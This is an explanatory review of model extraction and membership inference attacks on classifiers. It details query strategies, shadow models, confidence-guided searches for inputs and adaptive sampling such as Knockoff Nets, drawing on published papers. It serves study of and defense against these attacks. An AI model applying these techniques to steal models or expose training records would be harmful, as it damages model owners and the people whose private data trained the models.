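# Does an attacker need data like the training data? Query similarity and query volume in membership inference and model extraction

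## What are membership and extraction attacks, and where does the attacker's data enter?

Model extraction and membership inference are two attacks on machine-learning models, which are programs that have learned a task from examples. In model extraction, an attacker builds a working copy of somebody else's model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was among the examples the model learned from. Both attacks can run through the ordinary interface that customers use to send inputs to the model and read its answers, so neither requires breaking into the owner's computers.

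It is less obvious what the attacker should send. One argument is that the best inputs resemble the owner's training data, and that an attacker can find such inputs by keeping those that get confident predictions from the model. Keeping the training data secret is a good part of a defense if resemblance is essential, but it protects the owner much less if an attacker can make up for poor inputs by sending more of them.

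Most of the experiments concern classifiers. A classifier assigns an input, such as a small photograph, to one class from a fixed list by computing a probability for every class. The probabilities add up to 1. Some services return all the probabilities, and others return only the label, which is the most probable class. The probability of that class is the model's confidence. The full set of probabilities is more useful to an attacker than the label alone. An image with probabilities of 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog" gets the same label as an image with 0.99 for "cat", but the probabilities show that the first image is close to the border between two classes. The attacker can query the model under attack, called the target model, but cannot inspect it.

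NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists model extraction and membership inference as separate privacy attacks, alongside data reconstruction, which aims to recover the training records. Model extraction, which copies the model, is easily confused with "training data extraction", a different attack that gets a language model to reproduce text from its training data.

### Copying a model

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) divides extraction into three steps. First, the attacker chooses a set of inputs. Second, the attacker sends them to the target model and stores each one with the model's answer as its label. Third, the attacker trains a new model, the substitute model, on the stored pairs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes the same sequence and excludes direct theft of the model file. It also mentions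 that the attacker can train a preliminary substitute, find where its predictions are uncertain or differ from the target's, and choose the next queries accordingly.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes Knockoff Nets, an attack on image classifiers in which the attacker has no access to the target's training data and does not know its architecture or even what its classes mean. The attacker queries the target with photographs sampled from ImageNet, a large public image collection, and records the full list of probabilities returned for each one. The attacker then trains a network that has already learned general visual features from other pictures to reproduce those probabilities. A weaker attack can work with labels alone. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), an early demonstration against the commercial services of BigML and Amazon, used confidence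 scores where it could, but also showed that an attacker who receives only labels can still train a potentially harmful copy.

Queries cost money and may arouse suspicion, so the attacker works within a query budget, the maximum number of inputs they can send. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, points out that researchers often confuse this budget with the number of queries an attack needs. For example, an attack with a budget of 50,000 queries may have stopped improving after 20,000.

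How good is the copy? There are two common answers. Write $f$ for the target model, $\hat f$ for the substitute, and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for a set of test inputs with true labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big],\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute labels correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the target, whether or not that label is correct.

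For example, a target model might label ten test images, each of a cat or a dog, and get only images 9 and 10 wrong. A substitute that labels all ten correctly has an accuracy of 100 percent but a fidelity, or agreement with the target, of 80 percent. One that repeats the target's two mistakes has an accuracy of 80 percent and a fidelity of 100 percent. A third substitute that gets only images 1 and 2 wrong has the same accuracy as the target, 80 percent, but agrees with it on only six of the ten images.

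Whether accuracy or fidelity matters depends on what the attacker wants. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the task well and has no use for the target's mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a substitute model for preparing further attacks, so the copy has to reproduce the target's mistakes too.

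Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Jagielski and colleagues define it relative to a chosen distribution, and they call a copy "functionally equivalent" only if it agrees with the target on every possible input. Researchers usually test on images from the training distribution, the source of the owner's training data. This is reasonable because the owner built the model for such images. But an attacker who draws queries from the same source is then training the substitute on the same kind of images that appear in the test.

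Substitutes with similarly high fidelity to the target can still differ from one another. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) extracted a substitute for each dataset and attack, then generated thousands of variants of it by dropout, randomly switching off between 1 and 10 percent of the network's units. In detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, the variants' fidelity stayed close to 96 percent, and none disagreed with the extracted substitute on more than about 4 percent of the images. Yet the share of images on which at least one variant disagreed with it, which Baltz and colleagues call ambiguity, rose from 30 to 72 percent under Knockoff Nets as the dropout rate increased. The variants also differed in their confidence scores and, when predicting income and employment from census data, in how unequal their predictions were for White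 and Black respondents.

The ambiguity figures are less alarming than they look, because an image counts as ambiguous if even one variant among thousands disagrees. The figure therefore rises with the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants flipped a different 0.02 percent of the inputs, every input would count as ambiguous. The variants are also perturbations of one extracted model, whereas separate attackers would each run their own extraction, and this experiment does not show how far their copies would diverge. Still, a substitute's fidelity does not determine its confidence scores or its behavior toward particular groups. An attacker who plans to run membership inference on the copy also needs the confidence scores to be right. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) adds that evaluation methods differ significantly between kinds of attack. A claim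 that an attack succeeded therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure the researchers used.

### Testing whether a record was in the training set

Membership inference starts from a record that the attacker already holds. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, state the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

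1. The challenger draws a training set from some distribution and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either a record from the training set (a member) or a fresh record from the same distribution that is not in the training set (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the record and its true label, may query the model, may draw further examples from the distribution, and guesses which way the coin fell.

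In the simplest strategy, the attacker guesses "member" if the model's loss on a record falls below a threshold. This relies on training having lowered the model's loss on its training examples. For a classifier, the loss on a record is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the record's true class, so a high probability means a low loss.

More elaborate attacks estimate what loss, or what list of probabilities, to expect for members and for non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models for this purpose. The attacker trains several shadow models, of the same kind as the target, on his or her own data. Because the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, he or she can label its outputs as belonging to members or non-members. The attacker then trains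 a classifier on these labeled outputs to predict, from the target's output on a record, whether that record was in the target's training data.

Shokri and colleagues scored their attacks by precision and recall. Precision is the share of records the attacker called members that are members. Recall is the share of all members that the attacker found. They tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing gives a precision of one half.

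Precision depends heavily on that even split. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack that flags 50 percent of members and 10 percent of non-members has a precision of 83 percent, because 500 of its 600 flags are correct. With 1,000 members among 100,000 records, the same attack flags 500 members and 9,900 non-members, and its precision falls below 5 percent. Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer two rates that do not change with the mix. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. They recommend fixing the false-positive rate at a very low value, such as 0.1 percent, and reporting the true-positive rate at that value.

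Their reason is that averages hide the cases that matter for privacy. An attack that identifies a known 0.1 percent of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has the same average success as one that is right about every user with a probability of 50.05 percent, but only the first exposes anyone. The loss threshold has this problem in practice. Against an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, it guessed correctly 60 percent of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

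### Where similar data can help

In extraction, the attacker's data are the queries. The attacker chooses which inputs to send, and the substitute learns only from the answers to them. The question of whether similar data help is therefore whether extraction works better when the query distribution, from which the attacker draws these inputs, resembles the distribution of the training data.

In membership inference, unlike extraction, the attacker already has the record to test, so there is no question of whether to send something more like the training data. Similarity can matter in the data used to train the shadow models, which should behave like the target. Shokri and colleagues obtained such data by sampling from known statistics of the population, using a noisy version of real data, or searching for inputs that the target model classifies with high confidence. With the statistics or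 the noisy data, the attacker needs to query the target only once, with the tested record. When a service returns only labels, the attacker can't calculate the record's loss from the output, but can send extra queries with slightly altered copies of the record to see how easily the label changes. Those queries are close to the tested record, whatever the rest of the attacker's data looks like.

The game defined by Carlini and colleagues also lets the attacker sample from the training distribution. Access to data like the training data is therefore part of the standard definition, although some attacks, such as the loss threshold attack, don't use it.

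For extraction, researchers sort the attacker's data into rough categories. The table orders them from most to least similar to the target model's training data. The target in this example is a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small color images in ten classes.

| Attacker's data | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | The target's own training examples, or some of them | The CIFAR-10 images used in training |
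| In-distribution data | Examples from the training distribution, whether or not the owner trained on them | CIFAR-10 images that the owner held back |
| Problem-domain data | Same task and classes, other source | CINIC-10, another image collection |
| Non-problem-domain data | Real examples that do not belong to the task | Photographs of house numbers |
| Artificial data | Output of a generator or a search procedure | Images from a diffusion model |
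| Random noise | The crudest artificial data | Pixels with random values |

Everything from the third row down is out-of-distribution data. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) counted how many of 44 earlier papers assumed the attacker had each kind of data. They found that 49 percent used non-problem-domain data, 33 percent original data, 27 percent artificial data and 18 percent problem-domain data, with some using several kinds. Problem-domain data is the least studied, although they consider it quite plausible that a real attacker would have it, since images are widely available.

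The boundaries between the classes are not sharp. In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues found no agreement on what "original" means. Some papers use the word only for the exact training examples, others for anything from the same distribution, and the review follows the wider usage. That ambiguity may be tolerable for extraction, but membership inference depends on the difference between a training example and an unseen example from the same source. The review also classed a dataset as non-problem-domain if more than half of its images were unrelated to the task, so a sizable minority could still be related. It counted an attack as "data-free" if the attacker used no real images to train the substitute, even if they had used real images to train the generator.

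Researchers usually rank similarity by the name of the dataset and don't measure the distance between the attacker's inputs and the training examples. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber used CIFAR-10 as original data, CINIC-10 as problem-domain data and images from a diffusion model as artificial data. They generated the artificial images to approximate problem-domain data, so these may well be closer to CIFAR-10 than real photographs of house numbers are, even though they rank lower in the table. Named datasets also differ in variety and difficulty, so swapping one for another changes these as well as the similarity.

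## Does high confidence show that an input resembles the training data?

An attacker who has no data like the training data might be able to use the target model's answers to find suitable inputs. Shokri and colleagues argued in 2016 that a record should be statistically similar to the training data if the target model classifies it with high confidence. An attacker could then collect such records and train shadow models on them without knowing anything about the training distribution in advance.

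A model is usually confident about inputs that resemble its training data. But an attacker who relies on confidence needs the converse, that an input resembles the training data if the model is confident about it. The converse fails if the model is also confident about many other inputs. Whether the attacker encounters those inputs depends on where the candidate inputs come from.

### Building records from the model's answers

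Shokri and colleagues did not assume that the attacker has a pile of candidates to sort. Their attacker knows only the format of a record, meaning its features and the values each can take, and builds records from scratch. For a chosen class, the search runs as follows:

1. Fill a record with random values.
2. Send it to the target model and read off the probability of the chosen class.
3. Keep the record if this probability is at least as high as the best so far. Otherwise go back to the last record kept.
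4. Change $k$ randomly chosen features of the kept record and query the model again. After a set number of rejections in a row, halve $k$, down to a fixed minimum.
5. Once the chosen class is the most probable one and its probability exceeds a threshold, add the record to the synthetic dataset with a chance equal to that probability. If the record misses out, continue the search.

This is a hill-climbing search, because it only accepts changes that don't lower the probability. Large changes help at the beginning, when the record is random. Later they tend to undo what raised the record's probability, so the search makes smaller changes. If it reaches a maximum number of rounds without success, it stops working on that record.

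The attacker then trains the shadow models on some of the synthetic records and holds others back as non-members. Since both groups passed the same confidence threshold, the attack can't succeed just by calling every confident prediction a member. It has to rely on a subtler difference between confident predictions on training records and those on other records.

### What the purchase records showed

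Shokri and colleagues tested the search on shopping histories. Each of the 197,324 records has 600 yes-or-no features, one per product, showing whether the customer bought it. They grouped the customers into 100 purchase styles and used Google's Prediction API, a commercial service, to train a target model on 10,000 of the records to predict a customer's style. The search started by changing 128 features at a time and halved that number after every ten rejections in a row, down to a minimum of four. The confidence threshold was 0.2.

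Each synthetic record took 156 queries on average. The researchers made 30,000 records, so the full set took about 4.7 million queries, or 468 for every record in the target's training set. They compared these records with two other sources of shadow data, real purchase records that the target was not trained on and records generated from the marginal distribution of each feature. The marginal distributions show how common each product is but not which products people buy together.

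| Shadow data | Shadow models | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 20 | 0.935 | 0.994 | 0.07 |
| 30,000 records built by the search | 8 | 0.896 | 0.526 | 0.06 |
| 187,300 records from marginals | 20 | 0.795 | 0.991 | 0.26 |

The last column follows from precision and recall, because the test used equal numbers of members and non-members:

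$$\text{false-positive rate}=\text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

It is approximate, since it treats the published figures as totals over all the tested records.

The precision of 0.896 is the main support for the argument. An attacker with no real purchase data and no statistics about customers was right about nine times out of ten when calling a record a member, almost as often as an attacker with real data. Recall was much weaker, as the attack missed nearly half of the members, while attacks using either of the other two sources found almost all of them. Based on the calculated rates, overall accuracy is about 73 percent with the searched records and 87 percent with the records from marginals, so the searched records are better only for an attacker who cares a lot about not wrongly calling records members. The attacker with marginals also uses no queries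 to make shadow data, but must get the statistics from somewhere.

The comparison isn't quite fair because the search had fewer records and fewer shadow models. Shokri and colleagues note that more shadow models make the attack more accurate, so the search might have done better with 20. It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains.

The target's confidence in the records was also not high by ordinary standards. It averaged 0.24, which is far above the 0.01 each class would get if the model spread its probability evenly over 100 classes. The search stops soon after a record clears the threshold, so most of the records it produced only just cleared it.

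The attack's success is also only weak evidence that the records closely resembled real shopping histories. Shadow data only have to make the shadow models behave like the target, and being able to train them on the same commercial service may help the attacker a good deal. The records generated from marginals ignore every connection between products, so a customer who buys diapers is no more likely to buy baby food, yet the attack that used them found 99 percent of the members.

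For a few purchase styles the search failed, with a precision below 0.1, far worse than random guessing. Each of these styles made up less than 0.6 percent of the target's training set, and some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. Shokri and colleagues explain that the target had seen too few examples to model these styles with confidence, so its outputs gave the search little guidance. The search can only recover what the model has learned about a style, which may be very little if the style is rare.

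All of this evidence comes from a table of yes-or-no values. Shokri and colleagues also attacked image classifiers, but they trained the shadow models for those attacks on real images. They warned that the search works only if the attacker can explore the possible inputs efficiently, and that it may fail for high-resolution images and complex classification tasks. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values.

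To show how membership inference differs from model inversion, an attack that constructs an input to produce a chosen output, they also ran model inversion on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They asked for a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, but the resulting images showed no recognizable object. The best of them, such as the one for "truck", vaguely resembled an average of all the images in the class.

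### Sorting photographs by confidence

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 even if the input belongs to none of its classes, so a model with only the classes "cat" and "dog" must label a photograph of a house number as one or the other. The model first computes a score $s_k$ for each class $k$ and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

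Confidence depends only on the differences between the class scores. Scores of 10 for "cat" and 5 for "dog" give a confidence of 99.3 percent, and so do scores of −20 and −25. Confidence therefore shows how far one class's score exceeds the others, but not whether the input is a plausible example of any class.

In practice, though, unfamiliar images may still tend to produce smaller differences, which would make confidence a useful but imperfect guide. Researchers have studied this question as out-of-distribution detection, which aims to identify inputs a model was not built for. The simplest detector flags every input that the model classifies with low confidence.

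Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established this detector as the standard point of comparison in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They measured it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen image from elsewhere. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100 percent. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes was 95 percent.

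An attacker can't simply keep every input that scores above, say, 90 percent confidence. In the same experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91 percent. Confidence still separated real digits from noise with an AUROC of 90 percent, because the digits usually scored even higher. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how confident the model is about real in-distribution data, which an attacker without such data can't measure directly.

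Later benchmarks use harder comparisons. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides the unfamiliar images into a "near" group and a "far" group. For CIFAR-10, the near images show other kinds of objects, and the far images include digits, textures and scenes. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) reports results for new models trained on three of the same benchmarks. Its scores use the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes, instead of the highest probability alone. The table gives the AUROC in percent for models with ordinary training.

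| Model's training data | Near, 2023 | Far, 2023 | Near, 2026 | Far, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 83.5 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 85.2 | not tested | not tested |

These results are well above guessing, so confidence carries some information about where an image comes from. But it is a poor measure of how similar the image is to the training data. In the 2023 tests on CIFAR-100, the far images were slightly harder to separate from the dataset's own images than the near images were. On ImageNet the far images look much easier to separate, but that is partly true by definition. ImageNet has so many classes that Zhang and colleagues could not sort the other datasets by meaning, so they grouped them by how difficult they were for detectors.

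High confidence is also an imperfect sign of familiarity in newer network designs. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes results for Swin-T, a type of transformer, on ImageNet-1K. Plain confidence had an AUROC ranging from 72 percent on the hardest set of unfamiliar images to 90 percent on the easiest.

An attacker filtering images also needs to know how many out-of-distribution ones get through. In *Catalyst* (2026), a threshold that accepted 95 percent of in-distribution images for a CIFAR-10 model also accepted 58 percent of out-of-distribution images, averaged over six datasets. For a CIFAR-100 model, it accepted 80 percent of out-of-distribution images. A stricter threshold would accept fewer of these but reject more in-distribution images, which an attacker with plenty of candidates might tolerate.

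However, a strict confidence threshold doesn't always favor the images most like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports that a CIFAR-10 model's average confidence was 95 percent on CIFAR-10 test images, 76 percent on CIFAR-100 images, 80 percent on house numbers and 82 percent on blurred noise. Among the last three, average confidence tended to be higher for inputs less similar to CIFAR-10. An attacker who ranked these inputs by confidence might well choose blurred noise over CIFAR-100's photographs of real objects.

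Better detectors exist, but many use information that a querying attacker doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues tested one that measures an input's distance to the nearest training examples in the network's inner layers. It raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 to 90.6 percent on near images and 93.0 percent on far ones. An attacker would need the training data and access to the model's internals to use it.

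These benchmarks test whether confidence can separate the model's own classes from other classes, but an attacker would also want problem-domain data, such as photographs of the right animals from another website. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test in which blurred, restyled or newly collected images of the right classes also counted as in-distribution. This test was a significant challenge for all current methods. So a confidence filter may discard some of the attacker's most useful photographs along with the irrelevant ones.

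### Searching for images that make the model confident

So far the candidates have mostly been photographs that people took for other purposes. A search instead changes the input until the model becomes confident, so it can end up with images that nobody would have taken.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran a search much like the one for purchase records. They began with random pixels, made random changes and kept an image if the model gave some class a higher probability than it had for any earlier image. They halved the rate of change every 1,000 rounds. The search used only the model's output probabilities, so an attacker could in principle run it by querying the model.

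The search took fewer than 50 generations to find images that a handwritten-digit classifier assigned to each digit with at least 99.99 percent confidence. The images looked like television static. The search was less successful against AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59 percent, although the search reached 99 percent for 45 classes. This fits the warning by Shokri and colleagues that a search may struggle with larger images and harder tasks.

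But the difficulty was largely due to the way the search represented images. In a second version, Nguyen and colleagues evolved small networks that compute each pixel's color from its position, instead of changing pixels one by one. Such networks tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. After only 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88.11 percent, similar to that for natural photographs, yet most of the images were still unrecognizable.

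The images had some features of their classes. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Viewers could recognize a few of the images once they knew the label. Searching for high confidence had produced features that distinguish one class from the others, and these give some information about the training data. But the model's confidence was high even though the rest of the object was missing.

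Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the difference between two probabilities. A classifier estimates $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a class $y$ given an input $x$, but not $p(x)$, which is how likely such an input is to occur at all. The classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs into classes, and the region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the part that starfish photographs occupy. An image in this region that is far from the border with any other class can get a high confidence even if it is also far from every photograph.

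Nguyen and colleagues tested whether retraining a model with a new class for such images would fix this. It did not help for handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds. For ImageNet, the median confidence reached by a new search fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. The researchers suspect that the patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, so the ImageNet model may have learned to recognize this style of pattern in general.

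Hein and colleagues tested how well confidence separates real images from noise, before and after a search for noise that the model classifies with high confidence. They started with blurred noise and searched for a nearby image that raised the CIFAR-10 model's confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the search, confidence separated real images from noise with an AUROC of 83 percent. Afterward the AUROC was 3.5 percent, which means the noise almost always got a higher confidence than a real test image. An attacker who kept only the most confident inputs would have kept mostly noise. The search used the model's internal gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. An attacker limited to queries would have to estimate these gradients or search without them.

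Hein and colleagues also proved that a large family of networks, including ReLU networks, must be confident about some inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network is built from units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

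Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are only finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score for class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k\!\cdot x+a_k$, where the weights $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ belong to that region. If $m$ is the class whose score grows fastest, its probability is

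$$p_m(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq m}e^{-\alpha (v_m-v_k)\cdot x+(a_k-a_m)}}.$$

Since $(v_m-v_k)\cdot x$ is positive for every other class, each term in the sum shrinks toward zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability approaches 1. For example, with two classes, equal constants and $(v_m-v_k)\cdot x=1$, the confidence is 73 percent at $\alpha=1$ and 99.995 percent at $\alpha=10$. The input at $\alpha=10$ is ten times as far from the origin but no more like the training data. The theorem holds for almost every starting input if no two classes have identical weights in the final region.

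Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not settle the matter for images, because pixel values have a maximum and a minimum and so cannot be scaled indefinitely. They had to multiply the values of a typical noise image by 8.1 before the CIFAR-10 model reached 99.9 percent confidence. They then clipped the results to the valid pixel range, which at that factor sets nearly 90 percent of the values in uniform noise to the maximum. The model was still more than 95 percent confident about 99.9 percent of these nearly saturated images. The theorem also applies only to networks whose scores are piecewise linear. This excludes transformers, although they may not behave better.

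Some classifiers do not give high confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, an older design that compares each input with stored examples by distance, give almost equal confidence to every class there. They also trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on noise and on the highest-confidence images they could find near it. For CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on the noise images found by that search from 3.5 to 99.9 percent, with no loss of accuracy on real images. On CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC barely changed, from 86 to 85 percent. Whether an attacker's search for high-confidence inputs ends in noise therefore depends partly on how the owner trained the model, which the attacker may not know.

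### What the attacker starts with matters more

Bayes' rule connects how well a filter works with what the attacker ends up holding. Let $b$ be the share of in-distribution inputs among the candidates, $t$ the share of those that pass the filter, and $u$ the share of other inputs that pass. The share of in-distribution inputs among everything that passes is

$$\frac{t\,b}{t\,b+u\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a filter passes 95 percent of in-distribution inputs and 5 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, and the 5 percent is much better than the published results for plain confidence. If half of the attacker's candidates are in-distribution, 95 percent of the inputs that pass will be too.

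Now suppose the attacker feeds it random pixels. For CIFAR-10 models, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, put the chance that a random input is in-distribution at about 1 in 10 million. With the same filter, the share among the inputs that pass is

$$\frac{0.95\times 10^{-7}}{0.95\times 10^{-7}+0.05\times(1-10^{-7})}\approx 0.0000019,$$

or about 2 in a million. Out of 10 million random inputs, the filter would pass the one good input, if the attacker is lucky, along with 500,000 others. The filter has improved the odds by a factor of 19 in both cases, but in the second they were so poor to begin with that the improvement is worthless.

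Even the first case looks less favorable with more realistic numbers. The CIFAR-10 threshold in *Catalyst* passed 95 percent of in-distribution images and 58 percent of the others. If half the images in a pool were in-distribution, filtering with this threshold would raise their share to only 62 percent. For CIFAR-100, the share would rise to 54 percent. An attacker might gain more from a better source of photographs. Switching from a source with 10 percent relevant images to one with 50 percent multiplies the odds that an image is relevant by nine, compared with 1.6 for this CIFAR-10 filter. A stricter threshold could narrow that gap.

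A search changes the calculation again because it does not draw candidates at random. If it moved steadily toward realistic inputs, it would raise $b$, as Shokri and colleagues hoped. Their purchase results suggest that this can work to some extent on simple tables. But a search also raises $u$, because it keeps changing an unrealistic input until that input passes. In the experiment by Hein and colleagues, essentially all of the searched noise passed a threshold that accepted 95 percent of real images, so passing it was no evidence of resemblance.

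An attacker who already has photographs from roughly the right domain can filter them by the model's confidence to improve the collection somewhat. An attacker who starts from random pixels can search for inputs that the model classifies with high confidence, but has no good reason to treat them as stand-ins for the training images. Those inputs might still be useful for extraction, since a query can reveal something about the model without resembling its training data.

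## Should an attacker query inputs the model is sure of, or unsure of?

Model extraction attackers have used the target model's confidence in opposite ways. Some look for inputs that the model classifies with high confidence, because these may resemble its training data. Others look for inputs whose class is uncertain, which lie near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They borrow this rule from active learning, which tries to train a good model from as few labeled examples as possible.

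A toy example shows why the boundary is worth querying. Suppose the target labels each number between 0 and 1 as "low" or "high" according to a secret cutoff. Ten evenly spaced queries narrow the cutoff to an interval of width 1/11, or about 0.09. If the attacker instead always queries the middle of the remaining interval, where the label is most uncertain, ten queries narrow it to a width of $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. Querying 0.01 or 0.99 would usually reveal little, because the attacker could have guessed the label.

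Choosing queries by the model's uncertainty is harder with images, partly because the model can be unsure of an image for two reasons. The image may show something between two of the model's classes, or it may belong to none of them, like a photo of a house number sent to a classifier of cats and dogs. An attacker who sends the house number learns little about how the model separates cats from dogs.

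### Rewarding confident answers

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tested an attacker that chooses photographs at random and an adaptive one that favors confident answers. The adaptive attacker's photographs are already labeled with categories such as "goldfinch" or "ladder", which need not match the target's classes. At each step, the attacker picks a category, sends photographs from it and computes a reward from the target's answers. If the reward is above the recent average, the attacker becomes more likely to pick that category again. The attacker therefore learns which categories to query, but doesn't assess individual photographs before sending them.

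The main reward is certainty, the gap between the two highest probabilities in the target's answer:

$$R_{\text{cert}}=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}.$$

An answer of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog" scores 0.98, the gap between the top two probabilities, while 0.51 and 0.49 scores only 0.02. The gap can vary even when the model's confidence in its top class stays the same. With 100 classes, an answer of 0.5 for one class scores 0 if a second class has the other 0.5, but almost 0.5 if the remainder is spread evenly over the other 99.

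On its own, this reward could lead the attacker to query one easy category over and over. Orekondy and colleagues therefore defined a diversity reward,

$$R_{\text{div}}=\sum_k \max(0,\;p_k-\bar p_k),$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ in recent answers. It is high when an answer favors classes that have not come up much lately. A third reward is the substitute's loss on the query, measured against the target's answer instead of a true label. The attacker can add the rewards together after rescaling them to the same range. Baltz and colleagues still ran Knockoff Nets with adaptive sampling in 2026, using a loss-based reward.

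Orekondy and colleagues attacked four image classifiers with 60,000 queries each. One of their image pools combined 2.2 million photographs from six datasets and included the training images of all four targets. The other two pools were ImageNet and OpenImages, another large public collection. The table shows how many percentage points the substitute's accuracy changed when the attacker switched from random to adaptive sampling. The adaptive attacker used only the certainty reward with the combined pool and all three rewards with the other two, because these choices had worked best.

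| Target model's task | Combined pool | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | +6.1 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Bird species | +6.4 | +1.7 | +4.5 |
| Indoor scenes | +8.0 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| Eye disease | −0.6 | −3.1 | +0.7 |

Querying images the model was sure of helped a lot when the pool contained the target's training images. Against the bird classifier, the adaptive attacker needed 10,000 queries to match what random sampling achieved with 60,000. But random sampling was a weak baseline here, because 60,000 random picks from 2.2 million photographs would include only about 160 of the classifier's 6,000 training images. The attacker's categories were also grouped by source dataset, so it could get most of the improvement by learning which of six datasets to query. A real attacker is unlikely to have a pool so conveniently organized.

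Orekondy and colleagues explain that the eye-disease classifier gave confident predictions for all images, so the certainty reward could not help the attacker pick out the relevant ones.

Orekondy and colleagues also compared the rewards for the object and bird classifiers, at budgets of up to 20,000 queries. With the combined pool, rewarding certainty alone worked best, and adding rewards for diversity and loss made the substitute slightly worse. Rewarding uncertain answers, the usual choice in active learning, did poorly. They attribute this to the reward leading the attacker to choose irrelevant images. With ImageNet, even the best combination of rewards did little or no better than random sampling.

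### Evolving images until the target is confident

An attacker without a suitable pool of inputs can try to make inputs the target model is sure of. *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) starts with a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. It trains the generator on pictures from outside the target's task, such as cats and dogs when the target classifies monkeys.

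For each image they need, they pick one of the target's classes at random and search for a list of numbers that the generator turns into an image the target assigns to that class with high confidence. The search starts with 30 random lists and runs for at most ten rounds. Each round keeps the ten best lists and adds 20 randomly altered copies of them. Unlike the searches over single pixels, this one can only reach images the generator can produce, so the results keep some of the texture of photographs.

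The search made the generator's images more useful for training the substitute. On the monkey task, where the target's accuracy was 77.4 percent, a substitute trained on images from the cat-and-dog generator reached 65.0 percent without the search and 71.6 percent with it. With a generator trained on celebrity faces, the search raised accuracy from 57.3 to 69.4 percent. On small grayscale images of clothing, it added 2.2 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the generator and the networks.

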